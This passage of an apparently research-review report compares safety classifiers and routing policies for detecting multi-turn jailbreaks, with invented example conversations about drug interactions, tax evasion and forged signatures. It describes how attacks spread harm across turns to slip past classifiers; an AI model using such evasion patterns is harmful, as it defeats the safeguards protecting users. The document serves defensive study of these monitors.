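| 6 | 0.697 | 0.575 |
| 5 | 0.668 | 0.522 |
| 4 | 0.648 | 0.494 |
| 3 | 0.630 | 0.512 |
| 2 | 0.609 | 0.488 |

The result for Llama Guard 4 is weak evidence of how well it detects attacks, because every conversation in the test is an attack. The test counted a flag as an error if the attack later failed, even when the flagged request was malicious. A classifier that gave every attack the same high score would have an AUROC of 0.5.

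The shape model seems to detect a weak early sign of how an attack will end. When it saw all six turns, only 32% of the attacks it predicted would succeed did so, compared with 22% of all the attacks. Part of the signal may come from differences between the chat models. Success rates ranged from 48% to 81%, so recognising a chat model from its replies would help predict the outcome. The test has no harmless conversations, so it can't measure how often the shape model would raise a false alarm on a pharmacy's website.

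### Comparisons on attacks and harmless conversations

Mishra and colleagues made a more relevant comparison using 750 of the CoSafe attacks, which they describe as human-written, and 222 real harmless conversations. Every conversation had three user messages. They had trained CRA-Net only on synthetic conversations. The two general classifiers were small and read the whole conversation.

| Classifier | AUROC | False positive rate at 90% recall |
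|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 0.997 | 100% |
| CRA-Net variant | 0.929 | 15.3% |
| CRA-Net | 0.919 | 16.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 0.695 | 100% |
| Weighted sum | 0.063 | 98.7% |

The two figures for Qwen3Guard can't both be right. A classifier that has to flag every harmless conversation to reach 90% recall has an AUROC of at most 0.95. If the AUROC is correct, Qwen3Guard separated the two groups almost perfectly without any training on CRA's data. The two figures for Llama Guard 3 are compatible.

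CRA-Net also performed worse than one would expect from its AUROC when it used the threshold the team had chosen on synthetic data. It caught only 20.7% of the attacks, though it wrongly flagged just 1.8% of the harmless conversations. An operator would need labelled conversations from its own service to choose a better threshold.

The team recommends CRA-Net where a general classifier would be too slow. The network itself takes 0.2 milliseconds for an eight-turn conversation, but computing its three signals takes about 73 milliseconds per turn. Llama Guard 3 took 84 milliseconds to read a whole eight-turn conversation. Speed is therefore a weak reason to choose CRA-Net over a small general classifier for short conversations.

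SafeDream's advantage over ordinary classifiers also looks large. It had an AUROC of 0.908 on its main collection, while the five ordinary classifiers scored between 0.650 and 0.818. However, those classifiers judged each turn separately, so the comparison doesn't show how well a general classifier would do with the whole conversation. Yan and colleagues also trained SafeDream on other conversations from the same collection. GPT-4o wrote the harmless conversations, and the team replaced any that one of three safety classifiers flagged, which removed some of the cases most likely to cause false alarms.

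### A general classifier with the whole conversation

*TRACE* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2026) compared several defences against attackers who adapt their messages to the chat model's replies, including a version of Llama Guard 3 adapted to multi-turn conversations. The TRACE model is itself a chat model, not a separate classifier. It is a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to reason about the whole conversation before each reply.

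TRACE first lists signs of manipulation, such as a false claim of authority or a request split into parts. It then scores a harmless and a hostile interpretation of the user's intent from 1 to 10, and rates the overall risk from 1 to 5. Depending on that rating, it answers fully, answers with caution or refuses. In attacks, it found at least one sign of manipulation in 4% of first turns and 85% of seventh turns, while the share stayed near zero throughout harmless conversations.

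Without a defence, attackers achieved an average of 74.9% of their goals across seven attack methods. The adapted Llama Guard 3 reduced this to 55.1%, and TRACE to 14.5%. But TRACE's training data included conversations from five of the seven methods. Averaging the published results separately for those five and the other two supports a more cautious conclusion.

| Defence | Attack success, five methods in TRACE's training data | Attack success, two other methods |
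|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 65% |
| Llama Guard 3, adapted | 65% | 31% |
| TRACE | 13% | 20% |

On the unfamiliar attack methods, TRACE's advantage over Llama Guard 3 shrank from about 52 percentage points to 12. On one of them, the difference was only seven of the 120 harmful goals. Llama Guard 3 cut one method's success rate from 80.8% to 25.8% but barely changed another's (90.8% against 89.2%). Access to the whole conversation is evidently not enough to catch every kind of attack.

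TRACE fully answered 93.3% of harmless but sensitive prompts, about the same as the undefended model and slightly more than the model with Llama Guard 3 (90.3%), so its low rates did not come from refusing more often. These were single prompts, though, so they don't show how TRACE would treat a harmless question late in a worrying conversation. TRACE also has to write its reasoning before every reply, which takes an average of 251 tokens even in harmless conversations.

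### Why the results conflict

The studies tested different models with similar names. CRA's Llama Guard 3 has 1 billion parameters, while the Llama Guard 4 in *PSYCHOPASS* has 12 billion. Qwen3Guard 0.6B was the smallest of the three and had by far the highest AUROC, so size doesn't explain the results. Its training may have prepared it better for conversations, but no study tests this.

Detection also depends on the type of conversation. Llama Guard 3 1B had an AUROC of 0.996 on CRA's synthetic conversations and 0.695 on the CoSafe attacks. Some of the synthetic attacks end with a request for the chat model to put all the pieces together, which may reveal the harm to any classifier that reads to the end. The CoSafe attacks instead refer back to earlier messages, as in "How many before she'd notice?", so a classifier has to use those messages to interpret the last one.

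Even Qwen3Guard's very high score may partly reflect the choice of conversations. The attacks and harmless conversations came from different collections, so they probably differed in subject and style as well as intent. A larger Qwen3Guard missed many of the full-length jailbreaks in Kim's experiment, though the scoring method used there may partly explain this.

The studies measure different things. Mishra and colleagues test whether a classifier can separate attacks from harmless conversations, while *PSYCHOPASS* tests whether it can predict which attacks will succeed. In the *TRACE* test, attackers can rephrase a blocked request and try again, so a classifier that catches most of their messages can still fail to stop the attack. The same classifier could do well on the first of these tests and badly on the other two.

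### Missing knowledge of the subject or of the sequence?

A general classifier might miss the pharmacy attack because it lacks the information that warfarin and ibuprofen are dangerous together. Or it might have the information but fail to connect messages from different turns. A domain-specific classifier would help with the first problem, but not necessarily with the second. None of these studies separates the two causes.

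SafeDream provides the closest evidence on whether the order of turns matters. When Yan and colleagues shuffled the turns, the detector's AUROC fell from 0.908 to 0.633, so it relies heavily on order. But a detector trained on ordered conversations would probably do worse on shuffled ones even if order were not essential to detecting attacks. The best ordinary classifier reached an AUROC of 0.818 on the same collection using only the highest score of any turn, which does not depend on order.

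The *TRACE* results also suggest that detecting these attacks depends more on following the sequence of turns than on specialist knowledge. The attackers pursued goals from general safety tests, and the training taught the model to recognise manipulation, not the language of a particular field. But the training changed the chat model's replies as well as its ability to detect attacks, and the results may not apply to an attack that depends on knowing how two drugs interact. MindGuard's adversarial test doesn't settle the question either, because the classifier was trained on both the language of therapy and examples of multi-turn conversations.

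An operator could separate the causes by rewriting each attack as one explicit request. For the pharmacy, this might be "How much ibuprofen can I give my mum, who takes warfarin, before she notices?" If the general classifier misses this too, it probably lacks knowledge of the subject. If it catches the explicit request but misses the same attack spread over four turns, the sequence is more likely the problem. The test also needs harmless conversations about the same drugs, since a classifier that flags every mention of warfarin would appear to pass both versions.

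Running the pharmacy classifier on the same conversations would then show whether domain training fixes either problem. If the classifier catches more of the explicit requests but still misses the attacks spread over several turns, sending all the later turns to it would not fix the main weakness.

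## How should a system choose the classifier for each turn?

An operator with several classifiers has to decide which to run on each turn. The choice can depend on the turn number, the subject or the score from a first classifier. The operator can also run every classifier on every turn, but this takes more compute and produces more false flags.

### Five policies on one conversation

Suppose an employer's chatbot answers staff questions about pensions and health insurance. It has a general classifier, a finance classifier and a health classifier. Each can read the whole conversation so far, including the latest reply, and flags a turn if it scores that turn at 0.5 or higher. The scores in the table are invented.

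| Turn | User's message | General | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Can I take money out of my pension early?" | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 2 | "How do I fill in the form so the tax office won't notice?" | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| 3 | "It's for my husband. He's on lithium and hates it" | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.15 |
| 4 | "Could he just stop this weekend?" | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.90 |
| 5 | "OK. Can I sign his part of the form for him?" | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.05 |

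At turns 2 and 5, the user asks for help with tax evasion and a forged signature. At turn 4, the user asks a reasonable question about stopping lithium, but the chatbot answers yes, and stopping it suddenly can bring on a relapse.

The next table shows five policies applied to this conversation. A classifier run is one classifier processing one turn, and a router run is one decision by the router about the subject.

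| Policy | Who reads turns 1 to 5 | Misses | Classifier runs | Router runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed by turn number | General, then finance four times | Turn 4 | 5 | 0 |
| Fixed once the domain is detected | Finance throughout | Turn 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Detected anew each turn | Finance, finance, health, health, finance | None | 5 | 5 |
| General first, doubtful turns passed on | General throughout, both specialists at turns 2 and 5 | Turn 4 | 9 | 0 |
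| All classifiers on every turn | All three throughout | None | 15 | 0 |

The turn-number rule requires the operator to pick one specialist in advance. If this employer had picked the health classifier, the rule would have caught turn 4 and missed the other two. Locking in the choice once the router detects a domain avoids that guess, but then one wrong detection or a change of subject affects the rest of the conversation.

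Detecting the domain at each turn catches everything here only because the router is always right. If it detected each change one turn late, it would send turn 3, which is harmless, to the finance classifier, and turn 5 to the health classifier, which would miss the forgery.

The policy that starts with the general classifier passes on a turn only when its score is between 0.2 and 0.8, so it misses turn 4, which scores 0.10. If the user went on to threaten a colleague, this policy would probably catch the threat, as would running all three classifiers. The two fixed policies would leave the threat to the finance classifier. A router that picks a subject each turn would need an option for messages that belong to neither field.

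### Running every classifier

Running everything is the safest choice for recall, but the false flags add up. If the general classifier wrongly flags 2% of harmless turns, a specialist wrongly flags 3% and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them flags a harmless turn is

1 − 0.98 × 0.97 = 4.9%

Using a general classifier and one specialist on every turn gives a 58% chance of at least one false flag over a harmless 17-turn conversation, compared with 29% for the general classifier alone. Adding a second specialist with a 3% false-flag rate would raise the combined rate per turn to 7.8%.

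Two classifiers usually make some of the same errors, especially if one is a further-trained version of the other, as MindGuard is of Qwen3Guard. If their false-positive rates are 2% and 3%, the combined rate would be 3% with complete overlap and 5% with none, so the 4.9% calculated by assuming independence is close to the worst case. But classifiers that share false positives probably share misses too, in which case the second one adds less recall.

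The operator can raise both thresholds until the pair's false positive rate is no higher than a single classifier's was. Any gain in recall that remains is a real benefit of the second classifier. Requiring both classifiers to agree would cut the false positive rate to 0.06% if their errors were independent, but the system would then miss any harm that only the specialist detects.

Classifiers can run at the same time, so the user waits only for the slowest. Parloa says it already runs all its filters on every request. A service with a single specialist classifier would run one more small model per turn.

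### Passing on the doubtful cases

A cascade runs a classifier that needs little compute on every message, and runs a second classifier only when the first one's result is uncertain. For example, if the first classifier sends 95% of harmful messages and 10% of harmless ones to the second, and the second flags 90% of the harmful and 10% of the harmless messages it receives, the cascade has a recall of 85.5% and a false positive rate of 1%. If 3.7% of messages are harmful, as in MindGuard's test set, the second classifier processes about 13% of the traffic.

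The first classifier clears 5% of harmful messages, so the cascade's recall can't exceed 95%, however good the second classifier is. Those missed messages probably include many that need a specialist classifier, such as harmful requests disguised by jargon. Pham and colleagues also found that classifiers can be badly overconfident on unfamiliar kinds of input, so a low score doesn't guarantee that a message is safe.

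SafeRoute, which Xue and colleagues describe in their survey of routers, sends hard inputs to a large safety classifier and other inputs to a small one. It assesses each input without the rest of the conversation. The large classifier need not have more knowledge of any particular field, so SafeRoute saves computation rather than adding specialist knowledge.

When the specialist classifier runs first, as in the system of Areias and colleagues, the second model can remove false flags but can't catch a crisis that the specialist missed.

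A cascade could also route messages by subject instead of by how suspicious they look. The general classifier in the benefits example rates turn 4 as low risk, but even a simple program could detect that the conversation is about medication. The health classifier would then check every turn about medicines, however harmless it looked.

### RouteGuard

*Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* presents the most detailed test of routing between safety classifiers, using a system called RouteGuard. The paper argues that one model struggles to learn many kinds of harm because each kind needs a different boundary between safe and unsafe. For example, an AI agent that deletes emails without permission breaks a safety rule, but nothing in the text is hateful or violent.

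The GuardZoo dataset, built to test this, draws on nine existing datasets. It has 32,460 samples, about half of them unsafe, in 15 categories of harm. The samples include single prompts, conversations and logs of AI agents' actions. About 35% of the unsafe samples fall into more than one category.

People labelled only 12,327 of the samples in GuardZoo, which its developers call human-annotated. Three language models, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 Mini and Claude 4.5 Haiku, first labelled every sample independently. For 20,133 samples, or 62%, all three agreed on both the verdict and the categories. The developers kept those labels, so any mistake that the three models share stays in the data.

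RouteGuard has a router and five expert classifiers:

- agent safety
- cybersecurity, which also covers copyright and confidential information
- physical harm, including self-harm, mental health crises and abuse
- non-violent misconduct
- social risks, such as hate speech, sexual content and misinformation

(The published list of the experts' categories leaves out one of the 15, terrorism and organised crime.)

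Each expert is a Qwen3Guard model with 0.6 billion parameters, trained further to name the violations in its own domain. If a text is safe or breaks only another domain's rules, the correct output is "none". The router is also a further-trained Qwen3Guard, with 0.6, 4 or 8 billion parameters. It reads the conversation and writes out a set of domains, which may contain several experts or none at all. If R is the set of experts chosen for a conversation x, and Eᵢ(x) is the list of violations that expert i finds, the final list is

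V(x) = the union of Eᵢ(x) for every i in R

If the cybersecurity expert detects a cyberattack and the agent expert detects an unauthorised action, RouteGuard reports both. If the router picks no expert, RouteGuard labels the conversation safe without further checks.

The table compares RouteGuard with single models on samples from the seven datasets that also supplied training data, and on samples from ToxicChat and OpenAI's moderation dataset, which the developers kept out of training. Macro F1 weights every category equally, while micro F1 pools all the category labels. Both scores use only the unsafe samples.

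| System | Correct verdicts, safe or unsafe | F1, unsafe | Macro category F1 | Micro category F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Familiar sources** | | | | |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, as released | 76.14 | 80.23 | 26.63 | 37.50 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, trained on GuardZoo | 88.99 | 91.26 | 70.54 | 71.84 |
| RouteGuard 8B | 89.19 | 91.48 | 70.99 | 72.21 |
| **Unfamiliar sources** | | | | |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, trained on GuardZoo | 81.45 | 36.94 | 19.23 | 23.08 |
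| Llama Guard 3 8B, trained on GuardZoo | 84.77 | 66.11 | 28.93 | 46.38 |
| RouteGuard 8B | 87.09 | 66.33 | 30.37 | 53.00 |

On familiar sources, routing adds less than half a point to the macro F1 of the best single model. Training on GuardZoo had already added 44 points, partly because the released model uses a different list of harms. The developers call the gains from routing modest.

The advantage is larger on unfamiliar sources, where RouteGuard's micro F1 is 53.0, against 46.4 for the best single model. But the two are almost equal at finding unsafe samples, with F1 scores of 66.3 and 66.1. RouteGuard's advantage is mainly in identifying the kind of harm, which matters if a self-harm flag and a fraud flag lead to different responses.

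Some of the small experts did very well in their own domains. The agent expert scored 94.4, compared with 83.1 for a single trained model with 8 billion parameters. But the single model scored higher on social risks, at 74.2 to 70.7, and slightly higher on non-violent misconduct. Specialisation therefore seems to help most where the harm looks unlike the harms in other domains.

The router matters at least as much as the specialist classifiers. With the same specialists but simpler routers, macro F1 fell to between 48.6 and 59.0. The developers also tried replacing the five specialists with five classifiers that each covered every category. With the smallest router, one version of this system slightly outscored RouteGuard on macro F1. RouteGuard scored higher only with a 4B router, so specialists are of limited use to an operator that can't route well.

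Letting the router choose no expert saves computation, because a harmless message then needs only the router. It also makes the router the main safety classifier. The experts can correct the router when it flags a harmless message, but not when it misses a harmful one, because they receive only the messages it flags.

RouteGuard chooses by type of threat, regardless of the turn number or professional field. None of its experts specialises in finance or medicine. In the benefits conversation, RouteGuard might send the dangerous advice about lithium to the social-risks expert, as misinformation, or to the physical-harm expert. Neither is trained in drug risks as a health classifier would be. The results also don't separate early turns from late ones, so they are evidence about specialisation in general, not about the turn-number rule.

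With a router, an operator can add a domain without retraining every classifier. RouteGuard's developers introduced the five domains one at a time, training a new expert for each and updating the router with 20% of the data from all the domains so far. Single models trained on each new domain in turn lost accuracy at naming categories of harm, while RouteGuard largely kept its accuracy. The operator of a benefits chatbot that later began to answer legal questions could add a legal classifier in the same way, provided they had kept some of the old data to update the router.

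### Messages that belong nowhere

A router also has to detect when a message belongs to none of its specialists. *Guarded Query Routing for Large Language Models* (Šléher, Brach and colleagues, 2025) tests this for systems that send questions to separate chatbots for law, finance and health. Its test set, GQR-Bench, is for routing to chat models instead of safety classifiers, but an operator might have specialist classifiers for the same subjects.

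A router had to send each question to the right field and reject messages from outside those fields. The trainable routers learned from about 9,600 questions per field and no outside messages, since nobody can collect examples of everything a user might send. The outside messages in the test came from seven datasets, which included hate speech, offensive posts in Danish and Slovak, and ordinary factual questions.

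| Router | Questions sent to the right field | Outside messages rejected | Time per message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95.7% | 88.0% | 63 ms |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.7% | 87.9% | 667 ms |
| WideMLP, threshold 0.99 | 84.5% | 91.3% | 3.6 ms |
| fastText | 95.8% | 68.9% | 0.09 ms |
| ModernBERT | 99.9% | 19.7% | 8.8 ms |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 26.4% | 99.8% | 47 ms |

ModernBERT, a small language model trained for the task, was almost perfect on questions about law, finance and health, but it also assigned about 80% of messages from outside those fields to one of them. An operator who tested it only on questions from the three fields would think it excellent. In a moderation system, it would send most hate speech to a specialist classifier for law, finance or health.

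WideMLP, a simple network that mostly ignores word order, did much better overall. Lowering its threshold from 0.99 to 0.75 raised its accuracy on the three fields from 84.5% to 93.7%, but it then rejected only 73.3% of messages outside those fields.

A moderation system can use a high threshold because it can send rejected messages to the general classifier, so a wrongly rejected finance question still gets a check. The operator could instead run the general classifier on every turn and use the router only to add a specialist. In the benefits conversation, that would take ten classifier runs and catch all three problems. If the router chose wrongly, the system would lose only the specialist's contribution.

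GQR-Bench probably makes routing look easier than it is in a conversation. Much of its out-of-domain material is abuse, which reads nothing like a question about tax or medicine. The two best language models rejected fewer than half of the out-of-domain questions about machine learning, although there were only 128. Every test item is also a single message, so the benchmark doesn't include messages like "Could he just stop this weekend?", whose subject is clear only from earlier turns.

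### When the subject changes

Safa and Şahin (2024), in *A Zero-Shot Open-Vocabulary Pipeline for Dialogue Understanding*, tested routing based on the conversation history using MultiWOZ, a collection of dialogues in which people book hotels, trains, taxis and restaurants. At each turn, a language model used the history to identify the service or services the user wanted. A later step then extracted details such as the departure time. The study did not include a chat-model router or a moderation classifier, but a system that routes turns to classifiers would also first have to identify the relevant domain from the conversation.

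The best models of the time identified the right services at about 96% of turns. Accuracy generally rose as a dialogue supplied more context, but it dipped around turn 8 for every model. Safa and Şahin attributed the dip to the number of users who changed service at that point, so it is weak evidence that the turn number itself matters.

Infrequent routing errors led to a larger drop in accuracy at the next step. GPT-4-Turbo got all the details of a booking right at 86.3% of turns when it was given the correct services, but at 79.6% when it chose the services itself, which it got wrong at about 4% of turns. Booking details carry over between turns, so an early error can make several later turns wrong. Routing errors should do less harm in a moderation system that chooses a classifier afresh at each turn, but could do more in one that fixes its choice after the first detection.

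Safa and Şahin told the models to judge each turn anew by what the user wanted and to ignore stray words from another field. Under this rule, a request for a taxi to a hotel is a taxi request, and a benefits user who says the pension money is for an operation is still asking about a pension. For a safety check, however, it would be sensible to let a message count under both fields. On a second dataset with more services, the models sometimes confused hair stylists with therapists because users make appointments with both. A router that made this error could withhold the mental health classifier from someone who needs it.

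In *Beyond Continuity*, Sinha, Steck and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models detect a change of subject. They joined the opening of one conversation to the opening of another, so they knew where the subject changed. Ten chat models classified each user turn as a continuation or a change of subject, and listed the earlier turns that were still relevant. The correct list was always empty at the join.

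The table shows results for five of the models. "Kept old turns" is the share of changes at which the model still listed something from the old subject.

| Model | Factual questions: F1 for changes | Factual questions: kept old turns | Personal chat: F1 for changes | Personal chat: kept old turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.97 | 0.3% | 0.76 | 30.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.94 | 0.6% | 0.70 | 10.9% |
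| GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.2% | 0.62 | 3.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.61 | 44.6% | 0.81 | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.62 | 88.2% | 0.55 | 94.5% |

These models are all from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. The result for Llama 3.1 8B is still relevant because Roblox Guard is built on that model. GPT-4o-mini had the best score for detecting changes of subject in personal chat, but it kept old turns every time, so detecting a new subject and setting the old one aside are evidently separate abilities. A phrase such as "switching gears" made the change easier to detect for all ten models, but a user trying to evade a classifier is unlikely to announce the change.

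Sinha and colleagues also moved the join from the second user turn to as late as the twentieth. F1 generally fell as the join came later, and they concluded that late changes are harder to detect. Part of the fall may instead come from how F1 is calculated, because a longer conversation gives more chances for a false report. Suppose a model detects 90% of changes and wrongly reports a change at 5% of other turns, and two turns follow each join. With the first turn left out, as in the study, F1 would be 0.90 for a change at turn 2 and 0.62 for one at turn 20. The share of changes at which models kept old turns doesn't depend on length in this way, and it fluctuated without a clear trend.

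None of the joined conversations went back to its first subject. In the benefits example, "the form" at turn 5 refers to turn 2, so a router that had discarded the finance turns when the user mentioned lithium would have trouble interpreting it. A system can avoid this by using the change of subject only to choose a classifier, and giving that classifier the whole conversation.

### Letting the message decide how much history counts

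Xue and colleagues offer a method for the opposite problem, in which old text drowns out a new request. Their router of chat models keeps a summary H of the conversation, with one part for the last two exchanges and another for everything so far. For each new message Q, a small learned gate computes

α = σ(W[Q; H] + b)

where σ squeezes the result to between 0 and 1, and W and b are values learned in training. The router multiplies the summary by α before estimating how well each chat model would answer. With α near 0, it judges the message almost alone.

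The gate averaged 0.78 on messages that depended on earlier turns and 0.28 on those that didn't, although it received no labels distinguishing the two. It also helped in long conversations. In a version that used only the current message, the error in predicted answer quality rose from 0.154 in the first two turns to 0.193 from turn 8 on. With the gated history, the error was 0.094 in the first two turns and 0.088 from turn 8 on.

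A router that chooses between classifiers could use the same gate, but it would need different training data. Xue and colleagues had every chat model answer every training message and scored the answers. An operator would instead run every classifier on labelled turns and record which verdicts were right. Nobody has shown that classifier errors are as predictable as the quality of an answer. The study also didn't include domain-specific chat models.

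Their work also shows that switching classifiers adds processing that a count of classifier runs leaves out. A model that has just processed a conversation can reuse stored results for the earlier text, while a model new to the conversation must process all of it. At 150 tokens per turn, a classifier first used at turn 10 must process 1,500 tokens, compared with 150 for one that has run on every turn. In a test with commercial chat models, accounting for stored results helped cut costs by about 20% compared with the best competing router. The savings would be much smaller for short conversations and small classifiers.

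### An experiment on the turn-number rule

Researchers could test the turn-number rule on one set of labelled conversations. They would run every classifier on every turn with the same history and store the scores. Because the conversations are already recorded, the scores can't affect later turns, so the researchers could calculate the result of each selection policy without running the classifiers again.

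The comparison should include the general classifier throughout, the specialist throughout, both together, a router that chooses by subject, and the rule in reverse, with the specialist on turn 1 and the general classifier afterwards. Without the two single-classifier policies, the rule could look good only because one of its classifiers is better everywhere.

Each policy should wrongly flag the same share of harmless turns, say 2%. The researchers would set the thresholds on separate conversations. This matters most for the policy that runs both classifiers, because each would need a false-flag rate of about 1%. They should also report false flags per conversation and for each range of turns, because a classifier may wrongly flag more turns as the conversation gets longer.

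The researchers should then report recall separately for turn 1, turn 2, turns 3 to 5, turns 6 to 10 and later turns, and separately for harm inside and outside the domain. The counts would also show what share of harmful messages belong to the domain, which can be compared with the threshold for switching. The researchers could put the same harmful message at several turns to separate the effect of position from that of content. For example, "How do I fill in a pension form so the tax office won't notice?" makes sense as either the first or the ninth message.

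Researchers could test whether the subject matters more than the turn number by changing the domain at planned points. Following Sinha and colleagues, they could join conversations from different domains at various points between turns 2 and 20. They should also include conversations that return to the first subject, matched ones that never leave it, and some with natural changes, since real users rarely change subject as abruptly as joined conversations do.

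| Better at turn 1 | Better at later turns | Policy the result supports |
|---|---|---|
| General | Specialist | Switch after the first turn |
| Specialist | Specialist | Specialist throughout |
| General | General | General throughout |
| Depends on the subject | Depends on the subject | Choose by subject |

If running both classifiers gives higher recall than any of these methods at the same false positive rate, the operator has to decide whether the gain justifies the extra computation.

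The experiment would need far more harmful messages than most existing test sets contain. If the two classifiers were tested on different messages, each would need about 290 harmful ones in each range of turns to distinguish a recall of 70% from one of 80%, with 5% significance and 80% power. If both were tested on the same messages and labeled a fifth of them differently, about 150 would be enough. Five ranges would then require 750 harmful messages, preferably from 750 different conversations. MindGuard's test set has about 42, which is 3.7% of its messages. At that rate, the researchers would have to label some 20,000 messages to find 750 harmful ones, so they would probably have to write most of the harmful messages themselves and have experts check the labels.
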